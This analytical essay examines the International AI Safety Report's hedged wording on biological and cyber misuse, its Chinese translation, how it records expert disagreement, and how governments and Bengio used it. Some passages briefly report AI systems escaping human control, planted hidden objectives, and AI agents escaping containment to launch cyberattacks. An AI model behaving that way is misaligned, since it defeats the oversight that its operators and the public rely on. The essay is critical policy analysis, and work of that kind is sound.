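| Limits the amount | AI has "some ability" to give instructions for reproducing known weapons | 2025 report | How much? |
| Claims only a possibility | Experts "could potentially" use AI models to develop more advanced weapons | 2025 report | How probable is it? |
| Leaves the effect open | It "remains unclear" whether AI will change the balance between attackers and defenders | 2025 report | Could anyone find out? |
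| Reports missing evidence | There is "no substantial evidence yet" that AI can automate sophisticated cyber tasks | Interim report | How hard has anyone looked? |
| Declines to exclude a danger | Large-scale cyber risks are "difficult to rule out" in the near term | 2025 report | What would rule them out? |
| Adds a counterweight | Real attempts to build such weapons "still require substantial additional resources and expertise" | 2025 report | Substantial for whom? |

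Hedges about amount are the easiest to overlook. "Some ability" could describe a model that repeats a textbook or one that can rescue a failed experiment. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a similar problem in public health. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top group of carcinogens. The announcement caused widespread alarm, largely because it did not make clear that the grouping reflects whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. Similarly, the statement that AI lowers "some barriers" to weapons development gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

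The 2025 report uses "remains unclear" for two kinds of uncertainty. For biological weapons, Bengio attributes the uncertainty to secrecy, bans on testing and a need for better evaluations. A government with access to classified research may be able to remove some of it. The balance between cyber attackers and defenders depends partly on things that have not happened yet, such as how quickly hospitals adopt AI defences, so classified research cannot settle it.

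After stating that an AI system had sometimes beaten experts at planning biological weapons, the report adds a sentence that tempers the claim. It is the only one of the six sentences that states a plain fact, so it sounds the most certain. But it does not distinguish between a lone novice and a state laboratory, and a requirement that would stop the novice might be a minor expense for the laboratory.

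The International AI Safety Report states in the cyber section's Key Information box, "In principle, the risk appears at least partially manageable". The three hedges ("in principle", "appears" and "at least partially") leave little reassurance, because the sentence would be true even if the risk were mostly unmanageable.

### What happened to the hedges in Chinese

Some hedges in the 2025 Executive Summary changed in translation. In English, state-sponsored actors are "actively exploring AI to survey target systems". The official Chinese translation, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues' *国际人工智能安全报告* (2025), replaces "exploring" with 利用, "to make use of", and so tells Chinese readers that state-backed attackers were already using AI for this purpose. This claim is stronger than the English one and closer to the evidence in the section text.

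The Chinese translators also made smaller changes. They omitted "some" where the English summary describes AI systems finding and exploiting "some" vulnerabilities on their own. In the Key Findings, they translated "evidence" of additional risks as 迹象 ("signs"), although they used the ordinary word for evidence in the same phrase in the Executive Summary. They translated "remains unclear" almost exactly, as 目前尚不清楚 ("not yet clear at present").

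The first two changes strengthen the claims and the third weakens one, so they look like ordinary translation choices rather than an attempt to push readers in one direction. They still matter if officials from two countries try to agree on what the evidence shows.

### From "no clear evidence" to "could not exclude"

The report's usual wording for biological risk changed between 2024 and 2026. Bengio's interim report stated that the available studies gave no "clear evidence" that current systems help people obtain pathogens more easily than the internet does. It added that future large-scale threats were "hard to rule out". The report therefore allowed for a possible danger from the start, but from models that did not exist yet.

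In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report stated that recent advances made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". That October, in the first Key Update, Bengio described developers' stronger safeguards as a "precautionary measure". The February 2026 Executive Summary stated that developers of models already on the market "could not exclude the possibility" that these models would assist novices.

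The source of the doubt also changed. In the first two editions, the writers themselves found future risks hard to rule out. In the 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues report what the companies could not rule out, without saying whether they agree, so an official who quotes this as the scientists' finding is misattributing the companies' view. The scientists' own assessment, in the section text, is that "substantial uncertainty" remains about how much AI increases the overall risk.

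Better models and a new uplift study justify some of this shift but can't explain all of it. The first uplift studies were too small to exclude a modest benefit from AI, so the later wording, that researchers could not rule one out, would have been equally accurate in 2024.

By 2026, there were documented cases of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks, so the report could describe what attackers were doing rather than what nobody could rule out. Biology has no comparable record, so the choice between the two phrases matters more there.

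### One result, two burdens of proof

The laboratory trial that came out just after the 2026 report shows how both phrases can fit the same data. In the trial, 5.2% of novices with AI finished, compared with 6.6% of those without it. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points lower with AI to about 6 points higher.

It is therefore accurate to say both that the trial found no clear evidence that AI helps and that it cannot rule out that AI nearly doubles a novice's chance of finishing. Neither statement is misleading on its own, but an official is likely to react differently to each.

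"No clear evidence of danger" suggests that a model is acceptable until someone shows that it is harmful, while "danger cannot be ruled out" suggests that the developer has to show that the model is safe, as a drug company must before it sells a medicine. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the same choice in statistical terms. A regulator can deliberately overstate the risk by using the upper end of an uncertain estimate, or deliberately understate it by using the lower end to avoid unnecessary rules.

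That choice is a matter of policy, and a writer who uses only one of the phrases can influence it without recommending anything. Bengio avoids this in the Chair's note on o3 by writing that no information was available "to confirm nor rule out" major new risks. Including both possibilities favours neither side and adds only a few words.

To decide what to do, officials also need to know how probable the danger is, and even the balanced version doesn't give a probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that two safeguards would each prevent €10 billion of harm if the danger is real. One costs €10 million and is worth buying if the probability of the danger is above 0.1%. The other costs €1 billion and is worth buying only if the probability is above 10%. At a probability of 1%, a government should buy only the first. "Could not exclude" is compatible with a probability of 1% and with one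 of 30%, so officials can't tell from that phrase whether to buy the second.

### Undefined words and missing probabilities

The lists of key definitions in the 2025 report's two misuse sections include "ransomware" and "toxin", but not "limited", "unclear" or "substantial". The closest the report comes to guidance on these words is a general warning in the introduction that in many cases it "does not put forward confident views".

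The adjectives before "evidence" are especially hard to interpret. In the interim report's Executive Summary, Bengio finds no "strong" evidence that current systems pose a biological risk, no "clear" evidence of uplift and no "substantial" evidence that AI can automate sophisticated cyber tasks. A reader can't tell whether these are three different standards or whether weaker evidence existed but didn't meet them.

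The 2026 cyber section comes closer to using a scale. In the table on recent trends, Bengio and colleagues judge AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations. For both, they cite several sources reporting that attackers use AI, and for phishing they add that the task is clearly within AI's abilities. The table has no percentages to show how far apart the two judgements are.

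None of the three editions gives a probability of a biological or cyber attack in its misuse sections. The 2026 report does give probabilities for AI progress. For example, experts in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute saw a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would reach 75% accuracy on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Because that forecast has a number and a date, readers can check it against the actual scores in a way they can't check "difficult to rule out".

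### How climate scientists do it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, gives its uncertainty words fixed meanings. The current system comes from Mastrandrea, Field, Stocker and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report on Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties* (2010). It has two scales. The first is for likelihood, the probability that something has happened or will happen:

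| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely".

The second scale is for confidence in a finding. As *ClimateX* (2023) explains, it has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quantity and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Earlier IPCC guidance defined "very high confidence" as at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, but the 2010 note removed these numbers from the confidence levels to keep the two scales separate.

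The likelihood scale measures how probable something is, and the confidence scale measures how well the evidence supports that judgement. Someone who has examined a fair coin can have very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not. The Key Information box in the interim report's biological section mixes the two. "No clear current threat" sounds like a low likelihood, but evidence is missing, so only low confidence is justified.

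Readers can misinterpret probability words even when a report defines them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked more than 200 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and give a number for each probability word. Their answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions, even when they had those definitions available.

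Budescu, Por, Broomell and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), with 25 samples of people from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Readers tended to interpret phrases such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the phrase, and this held across the languages.

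The participants were members of the public, and officials who work with risk assessments may do better. But if the International AI Safety Report adopted such a scale, it should print the numbers in the sentence itself. A glossary definition would probably not be enough, particularly for people who read only the summary.

### Would a scale work for misuse?

Any probability given for a biological attack using a current chatbot would depend heavily on judgement, because there have been few biological attacks and none that could show how often people succeed with such help. Climate scientists, by contrast, have long records of temperature and rainfall. A figure like 3% could look far more precise than the knowledge behind it, and newspapers would quote it without the explanation.

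Publishing an estimate can also make it wrong, because attackers and governments respond to it. If a report rates one route to a weapon as very unlikely to work, a careful attacker may try another, while a government may spend less on guarding the first. New models can also make estimates outdated, so a probability based on December's evidence may no longer hold by February.

The writers would also have to agree on what they were estimating. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that harm can be very unlikely in one interaction with an AI system but much more likely over a year of interactions. If each of 1,000 independent attempts in a year had a 0.1% chance of success, "unlikely" would correctly describe any single attempt, but the chance of at least one success that year would be 63%.

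Using the IPCC's calibrated terms would also be difficult in practice. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes how IPCC authors meet repeatedly to reach agreement and use the terms when they can't. Producing the AI report already takes more than a hundred people many months. Bommasani, who belongs to its writing group, argues that the report should stick to summarising evidence and that NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, should form the consensus. *Financial climate risk* (2024) reviews criticism that even the IPCC's own working groups conveyed uncertainty in different ways.

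Assessors can still give probabilities when base rates are missing, though they should do so carefully. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends subjective probabilities, which express how uncertain an assessor is after considering all the evidence. An assessor can give a range, such as 25% to 50%, and separately rate the strength of the knowledge behind it. The IPCC also allows its authors to base likelihoods on expert judgement.

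The fact that adversaries adapt is a less serious objection than it seems. The IPCC can't predict how governments will respond to its reports either, so it makes projections for different emissions scenarios. The International AI Safety Report could do something similar by specifying the attacker, the model and the date. It already uses four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, but it calls them all "plausible" without giving any of them a probability.

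Vague wording leaves the judgement to the reader. An official who reads "could not exclude" has to guess a probability, and usually knows less than the people who wrote the sentence.

The report would probably do best to use the confidence scale throughout and the likelihood scale only for narrow events. In the 2026 report, the claim that criminals use AI would deserve high confidence because many sources support it. The claim that AI substantially helps novices acquire biological weapons would deserve low confidence because it relies on a small study of written plans. These ratings would let a minister compare the evidence for the two claims, which the current wording doesn't. The report would also have to state the size of each risk, or readers could mistake high confidence for high danger, as with processed meat.

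For cyber misuse, the writers could also have given a probability that someone would publicly document a fully autonomous intrusion before the end of 2026. Readers could then have compared that probability with what happened. A single probability for "a biological attack using AI" would be much less useful, because the event is vaguely defined and the evidence is poor.

### The evidence dilemma

The remaining uncertainty leaves policymakers with an "evidence dilemma" about when to act. In the 2025 Key Findings, Bengio warns that early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared or even make it too late to reduce the risk.

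The dilemma arises when a danger grows quickly, because a government can watch a slower one and respond in time. Bengio's example of rapid growth is cheating with AI at schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. Schools could adjust to the cheating afterwards, but nobody could reverse the deaths from a biological attack.

One objection is that this framing favours early action, despite the rule against recommending policies. In the 2025 wording, a government that acts too early wastes some effort, but one that waits may lose its only chance to prevent a disaster, so most readers would choose to act.

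This objection is partly right. Early action can do harm as well as waste effort, and the misuse sections contain examples. Restrictions on biological AI tools could slow medical research, and safeguards that block questions about hacking could hamper the people who defend networks. The 2025 description of the dilemma omits these harms. The 2026 version is more balanced, with Bengio and colleagues warning that early measures may be "ineffective or even harmful" and may become entrenched.

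On the other hand, if acting too late really is worse than acting too early, it would be inaccurate to describe the two mistakes as equally bad. A government can repeal an unnecessary testing rule, at least in principle. A better criticism is that the report presents this imbalance as a general truth about AI, when it varies a lot between measures. Banning a whole class of biological tools would cost more and be harder to reverse than requiring companies to report test results.

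In a few places the 2026 report goes beyond describing the dilemma and gives mild advice that few governments would reject. In the cyber section, Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers "must therefore strike a careful balance", which includes encouraging a rapid response, supporting open research that strengthens defence and limiting the spread of offensive capabilities. Elsewhere they call contingency planning for several scenarios "essential".

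The 2025 Key Findings mention two kinds of system that may reduce the dilemma: those that trigger safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and those that require a developer to show evidence of safety before releasing a model. Bengio lists them together without pointing out that they put the burden of proof on opposite sides. The laboratory trial of novices would give a government no reason to add safeguards under the first kind, but it might not be enough to allow a release under the second, because it did not exclude a modest benefit from AI.

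## How disagreement among the experts was recorded

Under the UK government's procedures for the first two editions, the writers must state clearly in the text where experts agree and explain "where and why" the wider expert community disagrees. The procedures also set out a separate process for disputes within the Expert Advisory Panel.

### The formal procedure

The Chair has the final say, but the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring the panel to a consensus. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may have their objection printed in the report. The procedures do not require the Chair to answer it.

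Only panel members have the right to record a differing view. The writers and senior advisers do not, although they share the credit for the report and some of them run the tests that the misuse sections describe. A virologist in the writing group who thought a sentence about pathogens was wrong could argue with colleagues but, if that failed, would have to accept the sentence or leave.

### Ireland's two objections

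The interim report has a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish member of the panel.

Seoighe objected that the interim report's general tone was "excessively negative". The report states that people can still shape AI's future, but Seoighe feared that its language made the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might therefore take less notice of it.

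In the second entry, Seoighe asked for more on how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the way people get information, and on regulation that could reduce the harm. Seoighe also wanted future editions to cover human rights assessments, which can identify problems before developers build or release a system, and called their absence "a significant omission".

Neither entry records a dispute over a finding about biological weapons or hacking. The complaint about tone doesn't fit the biological section well, because that section's opening claim that AI did not present "a clear current threat" was more reassuring than the evidence allowed.

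The other 31 panel members recorded no disagreement. Some may have agreed with the whole text, while others may have got the changes they wanted during drafting or thought their remaining objections too small to publish. The page also shows the member's country beside the name, which could discourage a government's nominee from objecting in public.

The 2025 report seems to respond to the first objection. In the Key Findings, Bengio warns that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism" and insists that people's choices will determine AI's future. The report also acknowledges, in a new sentence near the front, that AI is helpful in most applications. However, one short paragraph on the same page contains the sentence "The stakes are high" twice.

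Seoighe's second request had less success. The 2026 report has a new section on human autonomy, but Bengio and colleagues left broader questions of rights and fairness to other assessments.

### What happened to the page

The 2025 report's contents list has no "Differing views" page. The rules of February 2024 covered both editions, and the UK government (2025) confirms that the contributors developed the report in line with them. Panel members presumably still had the option to record a differing view, but nobody used it to add an appendix. A line stating that no member had asked to do so would have been much more informative than the absence of the page.

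The rules also called for a review before any further editions. The UK government's notice about the procedures, last updated in July 2025, still says that members can have dissenting views noted. The only change it lists is a new set of panel members, so there is no public sign that anyone rewrote the procedure for the 2026 report. That edition's contents list has no page for differing views. In it, Bengio and colleagues say the panel provided "technical feedback only", which suggests it was more like one group of reviewers among several than a body whose agreement the Chair has to seek.

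The contributors' general statement about their disagreements also became milder. In the interim report and the 2025 report, they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about what AI can do, its risks and how to reduce them. In the 2026 introduction, they "differ on some points". The experts may have come to agree more, or the writers may have preferred a gentler phrase. None of the three editions lists the questions, so readers can't tell whether the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons is among the major disagreements.

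The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has a similar problem. It represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. This is candid, but readers still don't learn which points lacked support.

Before that panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a more informative procedure. It combined notes of dissenting opinions with votes in an advisory council, which would approve the final report by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. Readers could then tell a finding that passed by 21 votes to 9 from one that passed unanimously. But the council could also amend the wording by a two-thirds majority, which was meant to encourage "political buy-in". For a finding about weapons, it would be safer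 to print dissents without giving the council a vote, because a government unhappy with the evidence could then object to a sentence but not remove it.

### Who "some experts" are

With no differing views after 2024, readers have to look for disagreement in the text. There the usual phrase is "some experts", occasionally "many". The references are the only clue to who these people are:

| Edition and section | View | References given |
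|---|---|---|
| Interim, biological | "Experts disagree" on how much AI could help with laboratory problems, compared with internet search | None |
| 2025, biological | "Many believe" that recent advances, partly due to AI, may have made weapons easier to develop | 4 |
| 2025, cyber | "Some experts are concerned" that AI could improve attacks | 2 |
| 2026, biological | "Some experts argue" that equipment, materials and complex procedures still hold novices back | 3 |
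| 2026, biological | "Some experts" argue that AI makes weapons development "somewhat easier" than the internet alone does | 1 |
| 2026, biological | There is "ongoing debate" about whether AI mainly helps novices or people with expertise | 1 |

Counting references doesn't measure how many experts hold a view, since one paper can have twenty authors or summarise a whole field. Even so, "many" and "some" differ by only a few references, so a reader may imagine two large groups of scientists when the report is citing a handful of papers.

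The two expert views on novices in the 2026 report are compatible, because AI could make weapons development somewhat easier while equipment and materials remain serious obstacles. The experts disagree about how much easier AI makes it, and neither view is worded precisely enough to show this.

The 2026 cyber section also records a disagreement about tampering, in which someone interferes with an AI system's development so that it later behaves in ways its users don't expect. Some researchers have argued that tampering could plant hidden objectives that are hard to detect, while others believe that security measures will be enough to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues cite two works for the first view and one of the same two for the second. The shared work may well discuss both positions fairly, but a reader who doesn't check the citation numbers will assume that each view has its own sources.

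The text also doesn't give the experts' professions. A microbiologist probably knows more about whether a beginner can grow a virus, and a machine-learning researcher probably knows more about how good next year's models will be. Describing both as "some experts" gives their opinions equal weight on both questions.

Attribution also affects which view looks normal. In the interim Executive Summary, Bengio writes that "some experts" have expressed concern about AI and biological weapons, then says there is no strong evidence that current systems pose this risk. This wording makes the worried experts seem to have gone beyond the evidence. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues state in their own voice that AI systems can lower barriers of expertise, and they use "some experts" for those who stress the remaining obstacles. New test results justify part of this change, but the laboratory trial published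 later that month supported the experts who stressed the obstacles.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about the future

The widest range of opinion appears in the Key Findings of the 2025 report. Bengio writes that some experts think risks such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, large-scale job losses and loss of control are "decades away", while others think AI could cause "societal-scale harm within the next few years".

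The International AI Safety Report presents the disagreement as a difference in how experts interpret existing evidence, but that is probably only part of it. Two experts can agree on every test score for o1 and still disagree about the risks in 2030, because one expects models to improve quickly and the other expects progress to stall. Even if they agree about the models, they can disagree about whether governments will respond in time.

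In the interim report, Bengio wrote that views on these risks often differ because people have different expectations about which steps society will take, how well those steps will work and how fast AI will advance. The 2025 Key Findings leave out this explanation, which would have helped a minister a great deal, because more testing can settle arguments about what current models do but not about what governments will do.

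Factual disputes about misuse need separate treatment from disputes about the future. Researchers can find out whether a current model helps a novice in the laboratory by running a large enough trial, but they can only forecast whether models will help novices in 2030. In the 2025 biological section, Bengio calls the credibility of the risks "an area of substantial debate" because nobody had published tests of novices doing laboratory work with a model's instructions. This is one of the section's best sentences about disagreement because it identifies the missing evidence behind the debate. However, it doesn't describe the two sides, even though Luca Righetti's dispute with OpenAI was an available example.

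The cyber section in the same edition has even less open disagreement. It mentions experts who worry about AI-assisted attacks but none who think the worry is exaggerated. It presents the question of whether attackers or defenders will gain more as one that nobody can answer. Some specialists surely have firm opinions about it, and an official would benefit from hearing the best argument on each side.

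### How the loss-of-control section does it

The 2025 section on loss of control sets out the disagreement much more clearly. It covers hypothetical scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio writes that some experts consider these scenarios implausible, some consider them likely, and others see a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention because the outcome could be so severe.

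The section then divides the dispute into two questions: whether future systems will have the abilities needed to escape control, and whether they would use them to do so. It gives evidence on both sides of each question. For example, more capable systems may find more ways to exploit mistakes in their training, but researchers are getting better at using AI to help people give accurate feedback. The section also records the experts' agreement that the systems of the time could not undermine human control. Neither misuse section in that edition has a comparable statement of agreement, although the procedures call for one.

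This openness partly reflects the lack of data, since expert opinion makes up more of the evidence when there are few experiments to summarise. Bengio also calls the probability of losing control "particularly contested" compared with several other risks. But estimating the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack also requires a forecast, and a similar structure would suit it. The writers could ask whether models can give a novice the practical skills, and whether a lack of materials could still stop a novice who had them. Officials would then see which question divides the experts.

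The loss-of-control section still doesn't give the number of experts in each camp. In the interim report, the middle group saw "low-likelihood risks", but eight months later the 2025 report described the likelihood as "modest". Neither term has a number attached, and the 2025 section doesn't explain the change. The experts may have become more worried, or the change may have been only editorial.

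An anonymous poll of the contributors would be an easy improvement. The 2025 report had 96 of them, and even a rough result, such as 20 expecting AI to give novices substantial practical help within five years and 50 not expecting it, would be more useful than "some" and "others". The poll would not represent the whole field, because the Chair chose the writers and senior advisers and governments nominated most of the rest, but it would show readers roughly how much the contributors disagreed.

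### Too alarming or too diluted?

Outside assessments have focused more on how the report is organised than on whether its misuse findings are fair. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), a think tank, published a paper on international assessments of AI after a workshop that July. The paper credits the UK-led effort with accomplishing "a great deal in a short time" and then discusses its limits. Because it has many authors, the paper includes its own disclaimer that authorship does not imply agreement with every point.

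Later exaggerations, such as the 77% claim about hacking, give some support to Seoighe's criticism that the report is too negative. The 2025 Executive Summary gives support to the opposite criticism, that writing for a hundred contributors dilutes the findings, because it reduced o1's 72% result to "sometimes". Since the errors go in both directions, careless summarising explains them better than a consistent bias does.

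In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio, the Chair, writes that it had been especially important to discuss capabilities and risks "in a balanced way", and that the next edition should in some cases be more explicit about how compelling individual studies are. He does not answer Seoighe's objection, which appears two pages later.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are well-known sceptics of dramatic predictions about AI. Narayanan was a senior adviser for all three editions, and Kapoor joined the writing group for the two full ones. Their involvement is good evidence that Bengio, the Chair, did not recruit only people who shared his concerns. It doesn't show whether they accept the misuse findings or consider the report alarmist. Neither was on the panel, so neither had the right to a printed objection, and neither seems to have commented publicly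 on whether the misuse sections are balanced.

### When Bengio speaks for Bengio

The Chair's own views are much easier to find. Bengio gave an interview for the launch of the 2026 report and addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Both went further than the report:

| Subject | 2026 report | Bengio's own statements |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more | AI's ability to help hackers has grown far faster than the ability to detect and block such use (interview) |
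| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities | It is one of three global threats, and the dangers of AI are "real and imminent" (speech) |
| Regulation | No specific recommendations | Governments should license frontier AI and require liability insurance (speech) |
| Proof of safety | Companies largely decide for themselves | Developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to release (speech) |

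Some of this difference comes from timing. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio refers to AI agents that had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks "in recent months", long after the report's evidence cut-off. A new edition written that September would also have had a more worried tone.

The report could not have included Bengio's demands for licensing and insurance, whatever the evidence, because its rules exclude specific policy recommendations. He also puts the burden of proof on developers, a choice that the report leaves to governments. The list of global threats in his speech begins with "Catastrophic misuse, for example by terrorists", but he doesn't discuss how much current models would help a terrorist. The evidence on that is in the report, which the speech never mentions.

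The interview is harder to interpret because Bengio spoke in two roles. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio was speaking as a researcher, not as Chair, when arguing that an international agreement on AI is in countries' rational interest, as with nuclear risks. The article makes the same distinction for a remark about whether researchers will learn to make AI safe in time. It does not specify Bengio's role for the comment about hackers, or for the conclusion that slow progress on managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Readers will naturally assume that both describe the report's findings, but the comment about hackers does not.

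Bengio's own views are also easy to confuse with the panel's because his name comes first in citations of the report and, as Chair, he has final say over its content. His personal website carries both the Security Council speech and a post about the report. The post, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, describes an international mandate and a panel of experts from 30 nations. A visitor who reads both pages could easily conclude that those experts also support licensing. They have never taken a joint position on it, and the 2026 report states that its panel "does not endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach".

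Sceptical governments have an obvious reason to distrust the report, because its Chair, Bengio, campaigns for regulation and also decides the final wording. The misuse sections don't justify that distrust, since they are far milder than the speech and leave open several questions on which he has a firm opinion. But a government that suspects him of overruling critics can't check whether he did, because the later editions have no page of named objections.

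## How governments and officials have used the conclusions

UK government officials predicted in a press release of 29 January 2025, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, that the 2025 report would become "the global handbook on AI safety". Officials have mostly cited the fact that many countries helped to produce the report, rather than using it as a handbook to look up particular facts.

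Officials can mention the report as a shared reference, cite it for a particular claim about biological or cyber misuse, or rely on it to justify a legal definition or duty. None of these uses proves that the report changed a decision, and officials can also be influenced by the report without citing it.

### The summit declarations

The writers finished each full edition in time for an international summit. Neither summit's declaration mentions the report.

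Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the statement of the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. They praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, but did not mention the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley Park summit had commissioned and which had come out less than two weeks earlier. They did reaffirm their commitment to a UN scientific panel on AI that did not exist yet.

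The signatories of the statement from the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 did not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. The only risk they named in their paragraph on trust and safety was to "information integrity". The United States and the UK did not sign, although the UK had commissioned the report and supplied its secretariat.

The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the draft that EU delegations received three days before the summit, did not mention the International AI Safety Report, so the omission was not a last-minute cut. Negotiators rewrote a sentence about existing AI governance after that, and they had time to add a reference to the report if anyone had wanted one.

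A year later, 87 countries, including China, the UK and the United States, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, as did the EU and a UN agricultural fund. In a paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and add that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They name none of these aspects, although the 2026 report, published 16 days earlier, describes several in detail. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from 10 February, contains the same paragraph.

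Negotiators tend to drop whatever any one government dislikes, so a declaration is a poor guide to whether delegates read the report and a better guide to what governments will say together. Because no government had a veto over its text, the International AI Safety Report could state that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. A declaration that China, Russia and the United States all had to accept contains nothing so specific.

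### British ministers and Parliament

Peter Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary, sent the 2025 report to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee when it came out, and promised to put a copy in the libraries of both Houses. In his covering letter, Kyle presented the report only as a shared reference. He described its mandate, panel and number of experts, and praised "significant progress made towards an international consensus", but did not pass on any findings about biological weapons or hacking.

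Kyle (2025) wrote to the committee again on 24 February to explain why the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute. Kyle said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and reported "a clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. Kyle cited no source for these statements, although the 2025 report has a section on each of the two dangers. The letter is mainly about misuse, but Kyle cites the report only near the end, for the possibility that risks might come "from the models themselves", a danger that does not require misuse.

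This probably reflects what each source was good for. On misuse, the government could draw on the institute's scientists, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, all of which Kyle mentions. Loss of control is more speculative and contested, so an outside authority is more useful there.

Kyle had announced the new name 16 days after the 2025 report came out. His stated reason is that the change brings the institute into line with public expectations, and the letter doesn't support crediting the report with it.

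The government could also have influenced the report. Kyle told the committee that the institute, which hosts the report's secretariat, would not focus on bias. A year later, the 2026 report dropped bias as a separate subject. Its writers said they wanted to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work, and there is no evidence that the government asked for the change.

Members of Parliament have also tended to look elsewhere for evidence on misuse. Opening a Commons debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed took his evidence on hacking from Anthropic's account, published the month before, of an automated intrusion (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He cited the figure of 80–90% for the share of the work done by AI and mentioned "minimal human involvement", but did not say that people had stepped in at the critical decisions.

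Mohamed quoted Bengio for scientific authority, but not the report. Bengio had said, as a personal remark, that people are "basically cooked" if they build AI systems that are smarter than them and compete with them. The report is harder to quote in a speech because nearly all its claims are qualified.

On 29 January 2026, exactly a year after the 2025 report appeared, a member of the House of Lords warned that AI could help individuals develop biological weapons. The speaker relied on Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and on a December report by "our own UK AI Security Institute", according to Westminster Brief, a website that republishes the parliamentary record.

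Five days later, another peer did cite the international report, which was coming out that day, and asked for an expert working group on superintelligent AI, according to Westminster Brief. The minister responded by pointing to the AI Security Institute, which had conducted "more than 30 such tests" in "the last couple of months", and did not discuss the report.

That number may have been misreported in the chamber. In October 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025), had told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023, a similar number over a much longer period. The two statements may count different things, or someone may have mistakenly described two years of work as two months. Either way, a government that relies on its own tests still has to summarise them, and can make the same kinds of mistake as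 the report's writers.

### The press release and "backed by"

On 5 February 2026, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report reissued its press release from two days earlier, adding a link to the report and a quotation from Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, whose country was about to host the summit. News agencies labelled the new version an update "for completeness", and it did not correct any findings.

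The release is more accurate on misuse than the report's Executive Summary in two places. It states that testing could not rule out that models would "meaningfully help" novices develop biological weapons, while the summary omits "meaningfully". It also leaves out the summary's mistaken claim that one AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and reports only that an agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a hacking competition.

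Both versions describe support for the report less carefully. They say it is "backed by" its Expert Advisory Panel and that more than 30 countries and organisations have nominees on the panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a page on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), lists 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. That makes 32, so "more than 30" is correct only if countries and organisations are counted together.

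The word "backed" is the larger problem, because the panel gave technical feedback and endorsed no policy, and many of its members are academics rather than officials. Some news coverage shortened the phrase further and presented the countries themselves as the backers. An accurate description would be that 29 countries each nominated an adviser.

The UK government had made a similar mistake a year earlier. Its press release described "100 world-leading AI experts put forward by 30 countries" and by international organisations, but those countries and organisations had nominated only the panel members, about a third of the experts.

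These phrases matter because they can lead a legislator to treat a sentence about hacking as something 30 governments have agreed on. When those governments had to approve the wording themselves, in the New Delhi declaration, they could agree on little.

### What happened to the hedges

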